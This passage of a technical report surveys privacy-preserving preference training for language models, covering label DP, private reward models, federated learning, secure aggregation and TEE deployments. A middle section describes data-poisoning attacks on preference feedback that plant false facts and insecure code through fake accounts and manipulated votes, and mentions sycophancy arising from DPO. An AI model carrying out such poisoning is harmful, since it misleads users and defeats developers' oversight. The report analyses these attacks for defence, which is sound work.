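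Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO, their label-private version of DPO, on three preference benchmarks with Llama, Pythia and Qwen models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They report that it outperformed existing private methods with no notable loss of model quality, even for the largest model.

Their method multiplies each comparison's loss by a random factor, chosen so that the average gradient remains correct. It doesn't need to compute a separate gradient for each comparison, each of which would take more than 100 GB of memory for a model with over 30 billion parameters. This makes label privacy practical on the systems that developers use for large models. But the method still randomizes each comparison separately, as in local DP, so the noise in a sum of gradients grows with the number of comparisons.

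PrivDPO's privacy loss also grows with each pass over the data. With randomised response, a phone can randomise a label once, and the server can then train on the result any number of times without further privacy loss.

### Protecting the whole comparison

Label DP leaves the prompt exposed, which would be a serious problem for Ana. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) protect the prompt, both responses and the label of one comparison under central DP. They add noise only while training the reward model, and everything they do with its scores afterwards is post-processing.

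They argue that a reward model tolerates privacy noise better than a language model does. If the scoring head receives feature vectors of length at most L, the gradient of one comparison has length at most 2L, so clipping at 2L never changes it. The gradients in DPO and PPO contain the gradient of a response's log-probability, which can be extremely large when the response is improbable. Clipping then shortens many gradients and biases the training.

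Cho and Sun proved that, apart from constants and logarithms, the reward lost by the final model is at most

ηd/n + ηd / (n²ε²),

where d is the number of features and η controls how far the final model may move from its starting version. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it is 1/(nε²) times the first. They also proved a lower bound that matches this result when n is large enough compared with d/ε.

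The accuracy lost to privacy can grow faster with d than the formula shows, because the constants depend on how much the answers differ in the least varied direction of the feature space. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that for features of limited length, this variation is at most of the order of 1/d.

In their main experiment, Cho and Sun trained a scoring head on Gemma-2B-IT, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used 32,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF for training and 8,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which each method scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

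| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and private policy training | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The private reward model did best, but the comparison is uneven. Its row used reward scores, while the other two rows used the total log-probability that the language model gave each response. Total log-probability tends to favour short responses, regardless of what the model has learned about preferences.

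Cho and Sun also give no result for the same scoring head trained without noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy private training lost. The small improvement between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 suggests that noise was not the main limit. Cho and Sun think the main limit was the fixed features.

In simulations with 7 features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, the advantage of a private reward model over private DPO depended on η, which controls how close the final model must stay to its starting version. When the model had to stay close, private DPO left it nearly five times as far from the best possible result as it was before training, while the private reward model more than halved the original distance. With a looser limit and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better.

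The developer can use the private reward model by generating several responses and choosing the one with the highest score. Cho and Sun demonstrate this with a request for a company executive's phone number. The selected response contained an invented number when there were two or four candidates, and was a refusal when there were eight or more. This method can't produce a good response if all the candidates are bad, even if the reward model scores them well.

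### Adding noise at every stage

An earlier Microsoft study, *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023), made the whole training process private by adding noise during fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. It provided central DP at the level of a single record. Each record appeared in only one of the three stages, so the stages' epsilons did not have to be added together.

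Their best-known result comes from training models to write positive film reviews. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, received an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy. The best model without privacy was the smaller GPT-2 Medium, at 3.45. A sentiment classifier supplied the rewards, so this test used no human preferences.

A second test used 179,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table shows the average reward before and after preference training, scored by a reward model trained without privacy.

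| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

The loss here is much larger than in the film-review test. At ε = 4, the largest model kept 57% of the improvement that preference training gave without privacy, and the smallest kept 20%. At ε = 1, preference training made all three models worse. Wu and colleagues tuned their training settings at ε = 4, which may partly explain the result at ε = 1. They also set δ to 1/n, which is too large for a meaningful guarantee, though they state that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

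In *PrivMedChat*, Bhujel (2026) applies the same approach to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to doctor-patient conversations. The guarantee is central DP for one training record, with a total ε between 1 and 7 across all three stages. To make the preference pairs, Bhujel treats each doctor's real reply as the chosen response and has a language model playing a non-expert write the rejected one, so the preferences don't come from people choosing between answers.

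On 500 biomedical questions from the PubMedQA test, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct when the answer was "yes" | Correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| PPO without privacy | 63.6% | 82.6% | 52.0% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 1 | 55.2% | 97.1% | 4.6% |
| PrivMedChat, ε = 7 | 54.6% | 95.3% | 4.6% |

After training without privacy, the model correctly output "no" for many of the questions whose answer was "no". The private models still output "yes" for almost every question, even at ε = 7, so they showed none of that improvement on this test.

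Other measures were more favourable. Three language models rated the overall quality of PrivMedChat's responses at 2.86 for ε = 7, compared with 2.40 for a model fine-tuned without privacy or preference training. But the three models did not rate the PPO model trained without privacy, so their ratings cannot be used to measure how much the noise reduced quality. Bhujel concludes that private preference training recovers most of the accuracy lost to noise, but the PubMedQA results contradict this for medical knowledge.

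### Moving these results to phones

Most of these guarantees cover one label or one comparison, but AUP-RLHF protects all of a user's labels. If Ana gave 50 labels and the total ε had to stay at 2, simple addition would leave 0.04 for each. In the experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, even 0.1 per label produced no measurable improvement. This problem is especially serious for HH-RLHF, because a few annotators produced most of its comparisons. The results on that dataset are therefore little help in estimating how much accuracy would be lost by protecting everything one annotator contributed.

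The central experiments also rely on a trusted operator that pools the data and picks random batches. The operator of a server that coordinates phones knows who is in each batch, so the phones would have to add more noise or take part in fewer rounds to get the same ε against that operator.

Randomising labels is the easiest method to move to phones, since each phone can randomly flip its label before sending it and needs no secure aggregation. But the server must already have the prompt and responses, and the accuracy remains that of local differential privacy.

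The private scoring head is the most promising candidate for distributed DP because it has few parameters and its gradients have a known maximum length. If 32,000 phones each had one comparison, the same amount of data that Cho and Sun used, they could form five rounds of 6,400 phones, with each phone taking part once. At a noise multiplier of 5, this would protect each user's entire contribution at ε = 1.1 for δ = 10⁻⁶, without relying on secret batches. Cho and Sun leave secure aggregation and data spread across devices to future work, so it is unclear whether five noisy steps would be enough to reach 59% accuracy.

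A phone-based system would also need a different kind of accuracy test. The GPT-2 study scored summaries with a reward model, and Bhujel relied on text overlap, benchmark questions and ratings by language models. POPri's accuracy figures measure next-word prediction. To find out whether private feedback made a chatbot better, a developer would have to ask people to compare its answers with those of the same model trained without noise.

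## Bad feedback and minority preferences inside the sum

The accuracy estimates so far assume that people answer honestly and mostly agree. In practice, some users click at random, some try to manipulate the model, and some sincerely want something different from everyone else. A developer who can read the individual comparisons has a chance of telling these people apart, but secure aggregation gives the developer only the total.

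### What the developer can no longer check

A company that employs annotators can review their work and, for example, remove the data of anyone who always picks the left-hand answer. Feedback from the public needs similar sorting. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI evaluator separated reports of objective errors, such as broken code, from matters of taste, such as a wish for bullet points. Human annotators then checked its decisions against the prompt, the response and the user's comment. A model on the phone could do the same sorting, but nobody else could check its decisions.

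The developer also can no longer trace a harmful reward signal to its source. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave a language model chosen traits by rewriting about 5% of its preference data. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, emerged from ordinary DPO training without any rewriting. A developer with the raw comparisons could look for the ones that rewarded flattery. With secure aggregation, the developer can only examine or remove feedback a whole shard at a time, and each shard combines feedback from thousands of people.

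Totals also don't show how people disagree. If B gets 60 of 100 votes, everyone may lean slightly towards B, or two groups may hold firm and opposite views. Someone who can see several choices by each person can tell these cases apart.

### How little manipulated feedback it takes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model with only prompts and votes. The user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, and voted for that statement whenever it appeared. After training on this feedback, the model repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

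The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and only 2,000 training examples, of which 200 (10%) were malicious. A commercial dataset would be much larger, and 200 malicious examples might have less effect there. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data.

Other attacks needed a smaller share. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), manipulating 2% of the preference pairs gave a high success rate on two models that process both images and text. In an experiment in *SAFER* (2025), flipping between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train a reward model made it substantially worse at judging safety, while its scores for ordinary chat stayed about the same. Both attacks selected the most damaging examples from a larger set. Someone with fake accounts can't flip other people's labels, but can choose carefully which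 comparisons to submit.

### Why a contribution limit does not stop fake accounts

If each account may submit only one comparison, an attacker needs 200 accounts to submit 200 malicious comparisons. The limit makes the attack more expensive, but it does little to stop an attacker who can create accounts cheaply.

The DP guarantee also limits the influence of a group of accounts less than that of a single account. If ε is 1 for one account, it is 10 for ten accounts together.

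The noise doesn't hide a coordinated group's influence either. In the earlier example of 6,500 phones, with a contribution limit of c and a noise multiplier of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 5c in any one direction. Suppose an attacker pushes the model in a direction that honest feedback doesn't affect, such as towards a claim about an invented company. One account contributes c, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. If the attacker controls 65 of the phones, or 1%, together they contribute 65c, which is 13 times the standard deviation.

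Votes on a shared ballot are even easier to target. If 10,000 people each vote on one of 1,000 pairs, each pair gets about 10 votes, so 100 fake accounts that all vote on one pair will decide its result. The developer could assign pairs to phones at random, leaving about one fake vote for every ten pairs. But the server would then need a way to verify that each phone had voted only on its assigned pair.

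### Proving that a hidden update obeys the limit

These calculations assume that fake accounts obey the contribution limit. An attacker who controls a phone can change its software to submit 40 votes, or an update a thousand times larger than allowed, and the masks will hide this from the server. To prevent this, the phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden vector obeys the limit without learning anything else about it.

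*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) provides such a proof for Euclidean length. It uses two servers instead of masks between phones. Each phone splits its vector into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each server. Each server adds up the parts it receives, and the servers combine only their totals. Neither learns an individual vector as long as they don't collude.

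The servers check the sum of squares in arithmetic that wraps around, so an oversized vector can pass. For example, if the arithmetic wraps at 101 and the squares may add up to at most 4, the vector (10, 1, 1) passes because its squares add up to 102, which wraps to 1. PINE catches this by multiplying each entry by a random −1, 0 or 1 and adding the results. For an honest vector such as (1, 1, 1), the total is between −3 and 3. For (10, 1, 1), it is at least 8 in size unless the first multiplier is 0, so repeating the test a few times with new multipliers exposes the oversized vector.

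The proof adds 22% to the upload for a vector of 10,000 numbers and 0.49% for a million, while earlier methods added more than 1,500%. But Rothblum and colleagues use about 64 bits for each number, so a million numbers take 8 MB per round, compared with 2 MB for the 16-bit integers in the earlier examples.

Distributed noise also complicates the proof that a phone's update is within the contribution limit. With 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 5, each phone's share of the noise for a million parameters has a length of about 62 times the limit. If the proof covered the update after the phone added noise, it would have to accept vectors of that length, and an attacker could use the whole allowance to push the model in one direction. Even for a scoring head with 4,096 weights, the allowance would be about four times the limit. The phone therefore has to prove the length of its update before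 adding noise, and someone also has to verify the noise. With two servers, it is simpler for each server to add enough noise by itself.

Proofs also exist for systems with one server. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) describes a protocol that removes invalid contributions and still delivers the sum. With 1,000 clients, it takes three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for the earlier ACORN-robust protocol. Fewer rounds save time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one, but each client does about 1.6 times as much computation. The privacy proof assumes an honest-but-curious server, and the tests allow for at most 5% malicious clients.

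A simpler proof works for votes. *OPA* includes a variant in which clients prove only that their vectors consist of 0s and 1s. For a ballot, each client would also have to prove that the entries add up to at most 1; otherwise, an attacker could vote on every pair at once.

None of these proofs can show that a label is sincere. In the earlier example, Ana's honest update is −0.73x. If her phone falsely reported A, it would send 0.27x, which is shorter and so would pass any length check that the honest update passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can still misreport inputs within the permitted range. Rothblum and colleagues cite evidence that length limits stop many realistic attacks, but note that no method can prevent poisoning completely.

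Anonymous credentials can at least limit how often each registered user takes part. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds them to PINE. Each credential produces a pseudonym that stays the same within a round but changes between rounds, so the servers can spot duplicates without tracking anyone over time. If a submission breaks the rules, one committee can link it to other violations by the same unknown user. A second committee can help identify the user only after a set number of linked violations. Creating the credential data for a submission takes about 2 milliseconds. The system does not address shared credentials, harmful updates within the limit, or fake registrations, so an attacker who registers 200 times gets 200 valid credentials.

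### Why the server cannot simply discard outliers

Robust aggregation reduces the influence of malicious updates by discarding or down-weighting unusual ones. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVEFL*, describe three common rules:

- Krum measures the distance from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.
- The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, removes a set number from both ends and averages the rest.
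- FLTrust trains on a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction. Updates that point the opposite way get no weight.

Like AUP-RLHF, all three rules need the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. Kasyap and colleagues get around this by having several servers compute on encrypted updates. Before decrypting the intermediate results, the servers mask them with random numbers that preserve their order. The system ran up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier multi-server systems. The updates stay private if at least one server is honest, but the servers still learn how users rank, and therefore whose updates are most unusual.

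These rules are incompatible with distributed DP even with encryption. Krum returns a single person's update, which contains only that phone's tiny share of the noise. The trimmed mean can remove the noise altogether. In the heatmap protocol with 10,000 phones, on average fewer than one phone adds noise to any total, and its value is likely to be among the extremes that the rule removes. If only 10 of the 10,000 phones vote on a pair, trimming 100 values from each end also removes every vote, leaving only zeros.

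A developer can apply robust rules to the totals of whole shards without using any privacy budget, because those totals already satisfy DP. This helps if the fake accounts are concentrated in a few shards, but random assignment spreads them evenly. Grouping users by region or sign-up date might reveal a cluster of fake accounts, though regional differences among honest users could look the same.

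Honest disagreement is a problem for robust aggregation even when the server can see every individual update. Suppose 90 people push a parameter up by 1 and 10 push it down by 1. The plain average is 0.8. If the server trims 10 values from each end, it removes the entire minority and the average becomes 1. Krum would also choose an update from the majority. With FLTrust, the result depends on whose preferences are in the trusted dataset.

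Jiang and colleagues call this an open problem. They point out that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions may send updates indistinguishable from those of an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They suggest using a few trusted clients to define a safe range, or testing proposed changes on prompts where the safe answer is known. They say both measures would make attacks harder but could not establish which updates are honest.

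### A minority of one in ten

Adding everyone's votes can hide a minority's preference even if nobody discards its feedback. Suppose 100 people vote between responses A and B. Ninety belong to a group in which 60% prefer B, and ten belong to a group in which 60% prefer A. B then gets 58 votes on average, and a single reward model learns to score B higher for everyone.

The developer could keep a separate signed counter for each group. The table shows what happens at ε = 1 with discrete Laplace noise. The last two rows apply if each person may vote on up to ten pairs and the privacy guarantee covers all those votes.

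| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 90 | 10 |
| Expected margin | 18 for B | 2 for A |
| Sampling error | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| Noise with one vote per person | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Chance that the total favours the wrong answer | 3% | 28% |
| Noise with up to ten votes per person | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Chance that the total favours the wrong answer | 12% | 42% |

Each group's total gets the same amount of noise, although the minority has only a ninth as many votes as the majority. If each person casts one vote, most of the error in the minority's result comes from its small sample. If each person can cast up to ten, the noise is seven times the minority's expected margin, and the minority's result is close to random.

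Clipping can also reduce a minority's influence. Suppose 90 people choose B, 10 choose A, and the difference x between the answers' features has length 1. Without clipping, training settles where the model gives B a probability of 90%, because 90 updates of length 0.1 balance 10 updates of length 0.9. The minority's updates are longer because the model gives their choice a lower probability. A contribution limit of 0.5 shortens only the minority's updates, and the probability of B rises to 94%. With a limit of 0.2, it rises to 98%.

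### FedBiscuit: a vote among several selectors

FedBiscuit is a variant of FedBis that groups users with similar preferences. It trains an odd number of selectors, usually three or five, each of which chooses between two answers. After a short warm-up, the server sends all the selectors to every device. Each device tests them on some of its user's comparisons and reports each selector's average loss. The server assigns the device to the selector with the lowest loss, but moves some devices to their next-best choice so that the groups are almost equal in size. It regroups the devices at intervals during training. Finally, the selectors choose between new pairs of answers by majority vote, and the server trains the language model on the results.

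Wu and colleagues compared FedBiscuit with the single-selector version on Reddit summaries. The table gives the percentage of summaries that an automated judge preferred to human-written ones.

| Selector | Language model | One selector | Three selectors | Five selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma-2B | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-7B | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
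| Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma-2B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Gemma-2B | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | LLaMA-2-7B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

A single selector did better in four of the six cases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' regular meetings, which left little disagreement to model. On general questions, LLaMA's best win rate against GPT-4 was 5.6% with three selectors, compared with 5.3% with one. Gemma's best was 4.6%, with one selector. These differences are not much larger than the margins of error, about 0.3 points.

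FedBiscuit's design also does little for a small minority. With three groups of equal size, a minority of 10% makes up at most 30% of any group, so the other members mostly determine what that group's selector learns. Even a minority large enough to fill a whole group would lose the final vote two to one. Using several selectors mainly makes it harder for the language model to exploit any one selector's mistakes.

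The grouping step discloses information about users, because the server can see from a device's losses which selector best predicts its user's choices. If one selector favours religious answers, a low loss on it reveals something about that user. The device could instead choose its group privately and send a longer vector through secure aggregation, with a section for each selector and zeros in every section except its own group's. With three selectors, this would triple the upload, and every section would need noise. The server would also no longer see the individual losses it uses to balance the groups.

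### Fairness between groups

*APPA* is designed to help the groups that the model serves worst. Each group sends the server its scores for the model's answers. The server keeps a running average of each group's scores and gives groups with lower averages more weight in the next training step. For example, two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 27% and 73%.

The worst-off group's score improved by up to 28% compared with giving every group equal weight. The largest gain, from 0.36 to 0.46, came in a test where Gemma-2-2B ranked survey answers by popularity. When the same model predicted how countries' answers were distributed, the improvement was about 4%. In both tests, a separate model predicted each group's preferences from survey data, so no people judged the answers.

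APPA keeps each group's raw data away from the server but adds no DP noise to the scores. Noise would be tolerable for a single score in a large group. If 100 members each gave a score between 0 and 1, the noise in their average would be about 0.014 at ε = 1. But APPA needs scores on new answers at every training step, and each request would use more of the privacy budget.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the selector to each client. A small network on the device summarises the client's preferences as a list of 32 numbers, which adjusts the selector's choices. Because each client has little data, the device also learns from the lists of other clients with similar preferences.

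They tested this on HH-RLHF with simulated clients who each had comparisons about either helpfulness or harmlessness, but not both. The next table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of an untrained baseline. The minority made up 20% of the ten clients.

| Minority | Measure | FedBiscuit | Personalised selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients with helpfulness comparisons | Helpfulness | 44.2% | 64.9% |
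| Clients with harmlessness comparisons | Harmlessness | 70.2% | 87.2% |

This is a large improvement for the minority, although that minority was two of ten simulated clients with a single clear preference, who are much easier to model than real people. The loss of privacy is also large. Each client sends the server its list of 32 numbers, along with a measure of how much they vary. The server uses the lists to sort clients into groups and sends the lists to other clients. The method adds no DP noise, so the server and other clients receive a direct summary of what a person prefers.

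### Checks that do not need everyone's comparisons

A developer can recover some of the lost oversight without reading everyone's feedback. For example, it can employ trusted annotators and test every new reward model on their comparisons before using it. If the comparisons included code, this test would catch a model that had started to reward insecure code, but it would miss one that rewarded false claims about a subject nobody thought to test.

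To measure careless clicking privately, the developer could add a question with an obvious answer to the ballot and have each phone report whether its user got it right. Suppose 600 of 10,000 users get it wrong. If attentive people always answer correctly and random clickers are right half the time, about 1,200 users are clicking at random. At ε = 1, the noise in the count of wrong answers is only 1.4 people. The phones can also withhold the votes of users who fail. This removes careless users but not attackers, who would answer the test question correctly.

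The developer could also train on other data and use private feedback only for evaluation, by asking users whether they prefer the new model or the old one. With 10,000 honest votes, the sampling error in the margin is about 100 votes, and 100 fake accounts would shift the margin by about as much. That might change a close decision about whether to release the model, but it could not teach the model a false fact.

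To find out why people disagree, the developer needs some comparisons it can read. A panel of a few hundred people could agree to share theirs and vote on the same ballot as everyone else. If the panel is evenly split on a pair but the private total is 90% for one answer, the developer knows which pair to investigate. Fake accounts may have caused the difference, or the panel may be unrepresentative. People with questions like Ana's are probably the least likely to join.

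## Deploying and verifying the system

Google has trained models on real users' data with two kinds of private system. In the older kind, phones compute model updates and the server adds them up. In the newer kind, phones upload encrypted data and sealed server hardware trains the model. The published results cover typing and text selection rather than preference comparisons, but a developer collecting preferences would face the same choice between the two.

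### Smart Text Selection: noise on the phones

The system behind Smart Text Selection closely matches the gradient design described earlier. Hartmann and Kairouz found that 12 bits per parameter were enough to match the accuracy of central DP. The phones also used secure aggregation for debugging statistics, such as how well the model performs on each phone.

The system's ε is in the hundreds, which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee. Even at ε = 100, Ana's data could make an outcome about 10^43 times as likely. Hartmann and Kairouz had chosen the noise level to maintain the model's quality, and they used a test called Secret Sharer to measure how well the noise protected privacy in practice. The tester plants invented phrases, called canaries, in the training data. After training, the tester ranks each canary among similar phrases by how strongly the model predicts it. If a canary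 ranks near the top, the model has memorised it.

The reduction in memorisation mentioned at the start of the report comes from this test. Even small amounts of noise more than doubled the canaries' rank, so a canary in 50th place would fall below 100th. But this result doesn't put an upper limit on what a better attack could extract. Hartmann and Kairouz also acknowledge that a malicious server could bypass the guarantee by interfering with the key exchange or by adding enough fake phones.

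### Gboard: noise on the server

The stated guarantees for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, are much stronger. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports the first, from February 2022, for a Spanish model with a zCDP of ρ = 0.81. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty such models, with ρ between 0.2 and 2. That range corresponds to an ε between about 4.5 and 15.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is small enough for a population of millions. The models had a few million parameters, and each training round used about 6,500 phones.

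These guarantees require more trust in the server, because the phones only clip their updates and the server adds the noise. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, but the server still received the exact sum before adding noise to it.

Adding the noise on the server allows a more efficient method called DP-FTRL. With independent noise in every round, the noise in the model after 1,023 rounds is √1,023, or about 32, times that of a single round. In the basic form of DP-FTRL, the server instead adds noise to the totals of blocks of consecutive rounds, with block lengths doubling from 1 to 512. It can assemble the running total after any of the 1,023 rounds from at most 10 blocks. If Ana's phone takes part once, its update appears in at most 10 blocks, so each block needs √10 times as much noise for the same guarantee. The running total then contains at most √10 × √10 = 10 times the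 noise of a single round, less than a third as much as with independent noise.

The noise in one round therefore depends on the noise in earlier rounds, in which other phones took part. Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secure Stateful Aggregation* that ordinary secure aggregation does not suit this method unless people trust the server, and they propose a different protocol for it. A developer who uses ordinary secure aggregation and wants the phones to add the noise must use independent noise in each round.

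Xu and colleagues also had to limit how often each phone took part, so a timer on the phone made it wait at least a day between rounds. With a population of one million phones and 6,500 used per round, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds before the server has to use it again, so it may take part 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds. Repeated participation would be a greater problem for preference data, because far fewer people rate answers than type on a keyboard.

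Two other findings from Gboard apply to reward models. Pretraining on public web text saved about 1,000 training rounds, which reduced the privacy loss. Adaptive clipping, which adjusts the contribution limit during training, was less reliable than a fixed limit. With adaptive clipping, the German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

### Phones that never get a turn

A phone can train a model only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and the server needs thousands of such phones at once. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, give figures for a Japanese keyboard model that Google trained this way over 38 days. The server saw 35.5 million available phones:

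- 8.5 million contributed to the model.
- 20.5 million never received a task.
- 6.5 million received at least one task but never finished one, for example because someone unplugged the phone.

The server was also more likely to choose phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so the phones that contributed were not a random sample. In preference training, this would give less influence to people who rarely leave their phones charging on Wi-Fi, whatever the contribution limit.

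Memory is also a constraint. The Gboard models have fewer than 10 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the reward model considered earlier.

### Willow: one message per phone

Mask-based secure aggregation makes the waiting worse, because phones have to exchange keys before they can send anything. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 10 suitable phones connect every second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and by then some of the first may have disconnected.

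In Willow, each phone sends a single message whenever it is ready and can then leave. The protocol relies on a small committee of helpers, which may be other phones:

1. The committee members create an encryption key together, so that no member can decrypt anything alone.
2. Each phone hides its vector with a short secret of its own and encrypts that secret for the committee. It sends both to the server.
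3. The server adds the hidden vectors and, separately, the encrypted secrets, without being able to read either.
4. The committee helps the server decrypt the sum of the secrets, which the server uses to uncover the sum of the vectors.

Because the committee handles only the short secrets, its work doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. For vectors of 100,000 numbers, each phone uploads less than 500 KB and the server needs 0.4 seconds of computation per phone. For a round of 6,500 phones, the total is about 44 minutes of processor time, which the server could divide among many machines.

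Willow's privacy guarantee requires that more than half of the committee does not collude with the server. If the server may be malicious, a second group has to verify that the server counted each phone's message at most once. Like other forms of secure aggregation, Willow doesn't remove the need for noise or solve the problem of fake phones.

Other researchers have identified further drawbacks. *DisAgg* counts two rounds of setup and two of decryption for the committee. *OPA*, which proposes a rival protocol, says it is unclear how Willow would extend to many training rounds. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that the total verification work grows in proportion to the number of phones. Their version reduces this work enough for a committee member to check a sum over 8 million phones in under a second. They also closed a gap in Willow's security proof.

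Willow suits a shared ballot better than it suits gradient training. A ballot needs only one total, so people could vote at any time during a week. With gradients, each round still can't start until the previous round's updated model is ready, and phones still have to do the training.

### Moving the training into sealed hardware

The system that Daly and colleagues describe avoids these rounds by collecting the data first. It uses trusted execution environments (TEEs), server hardware that keeps data sealed from its operator and can prove which program it is running. For Ana's comparison, the process would work like this:

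1. The developer writes a training program and an access policy. The policy contains the program itself and fingerprints of the software allowed to run it. Both go into a public log that anyone can read.
2. A key management service, which also runs in TEEs, creates an encryption key. Ana's phone checks that the service's software and the access policy are in the log.
3. The phone encrypts her prompt, the two answers and her choice, ties them to the policy, and uploads them. The developer can store this file but cannot read it.
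4. When training begins, a TEE proves to the key service which program it is running. The service releases the decryption key only if the program matches the policy.
5. The program clips each person's update, adds the noise and releases only the resulting model. It can share the work with other TEEs after checking their software.
6. After a set time, such as 30 days, the key service deletes the key, and nobody can decrypt the upload any more.

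The public log prevents the developer from secretly showing Ana's phone a different policy from everyone else's. It also commits the developer to a policy before the upload, because a program written later cannot open data tied to an earlier policy.

The system also has to prevent the operator from running an approved program too often. If the operator could restart one round 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the results would reduce the noise by a factor of 10. The key service therefore records each program's progress. If a program that releases a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state it saved in rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. The service stores these records together with the decryption keys, so an operator who erased the records would also lose access to the data (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private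 analytics and insights into GenAI use*).

These checks prove which program ran, but not that the program protects anyone. Daly and colleagues demonstrate their programming interface with a short program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a sum. If one person can change the sum by 1, then with probability 1/21 the result falls outside the range possible without that person. The program's δ would therefore be nearly 5%, far too large for a real guarantee. The example isn't meant for deployment, but the hardware would run it just as it would run a program that protects privacy, so someone who understands DP has to read what is in the log.

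### Faster training and a smaller privacy loss

For the Japanese keyboard model, the new system received 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while 8.5 million phones contributed to the old system in 38 days. The two periods aren't directly comparable because the new system's training started after those six days. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data, and very few failed because of an interruption.

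Having all the data at the start also lets the program spread out each phone's contributions evenly. The next table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones' data in each round.

| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that used one phone's data | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

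Daly and colleagues then compared a new English model with the one in use, on 3.5 million phones each. People typed equally fast and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about equally often. The new model had a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one, which reduces ε from about 8.3 to about 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

In their overview of the old system, Daly and colleagues mention secure aggregation combined with distributed DP. But for the Gboard models they refer to the method of Xu and colleagues, in which the server adds the noise. The experiment therefore compares two forms of central DP, and the improvement comes mainly from better scheduling. The results don't show how a TEE compares with noise added on phones, which would be the more relevant comparison here.

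The largest model trained in the new system so far has 10 million parameters. That is more than enough for a scoring head with 4,096 weights, but the program would also have to run the large language model that supplies the head's features.

### Private insights into how people use AI

Cheu and colleagues have already run a larger language model in this kind of hardware. Their system analyses transcripts from Google's Recorder app to find out what people record. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, processes one transcript at a time inside a TEE and assigns it a topic. The program then counts the transcripts in each topic, adds noise to the counts and releases them. The noise would hide whether any one person's transcript was included, even if an analyst wrote a prompt to single it out.

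A developer could use the same approach for preferences. The earlier method for counting which qualities people prefer relied on a small model on each phone, which would struggle to recognise a correct answer. A larger model in a TEE could recognise correct answers better. Training a scoring head on Gemma's features would also combine two steps that Google has demonstrated separately, and Daly and colleagues hope to connect the two systems.

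A TEE would also solve some problems that secure aggregation creates. One program can add up everyone's data, so it adds noise once instead of once per shard. The program can also compare individual updates and discard outliers, as AUP-RLHF requires, without showing any of the updates to the developer. Fake phones can't weaken the noise, because the program adds all of it.

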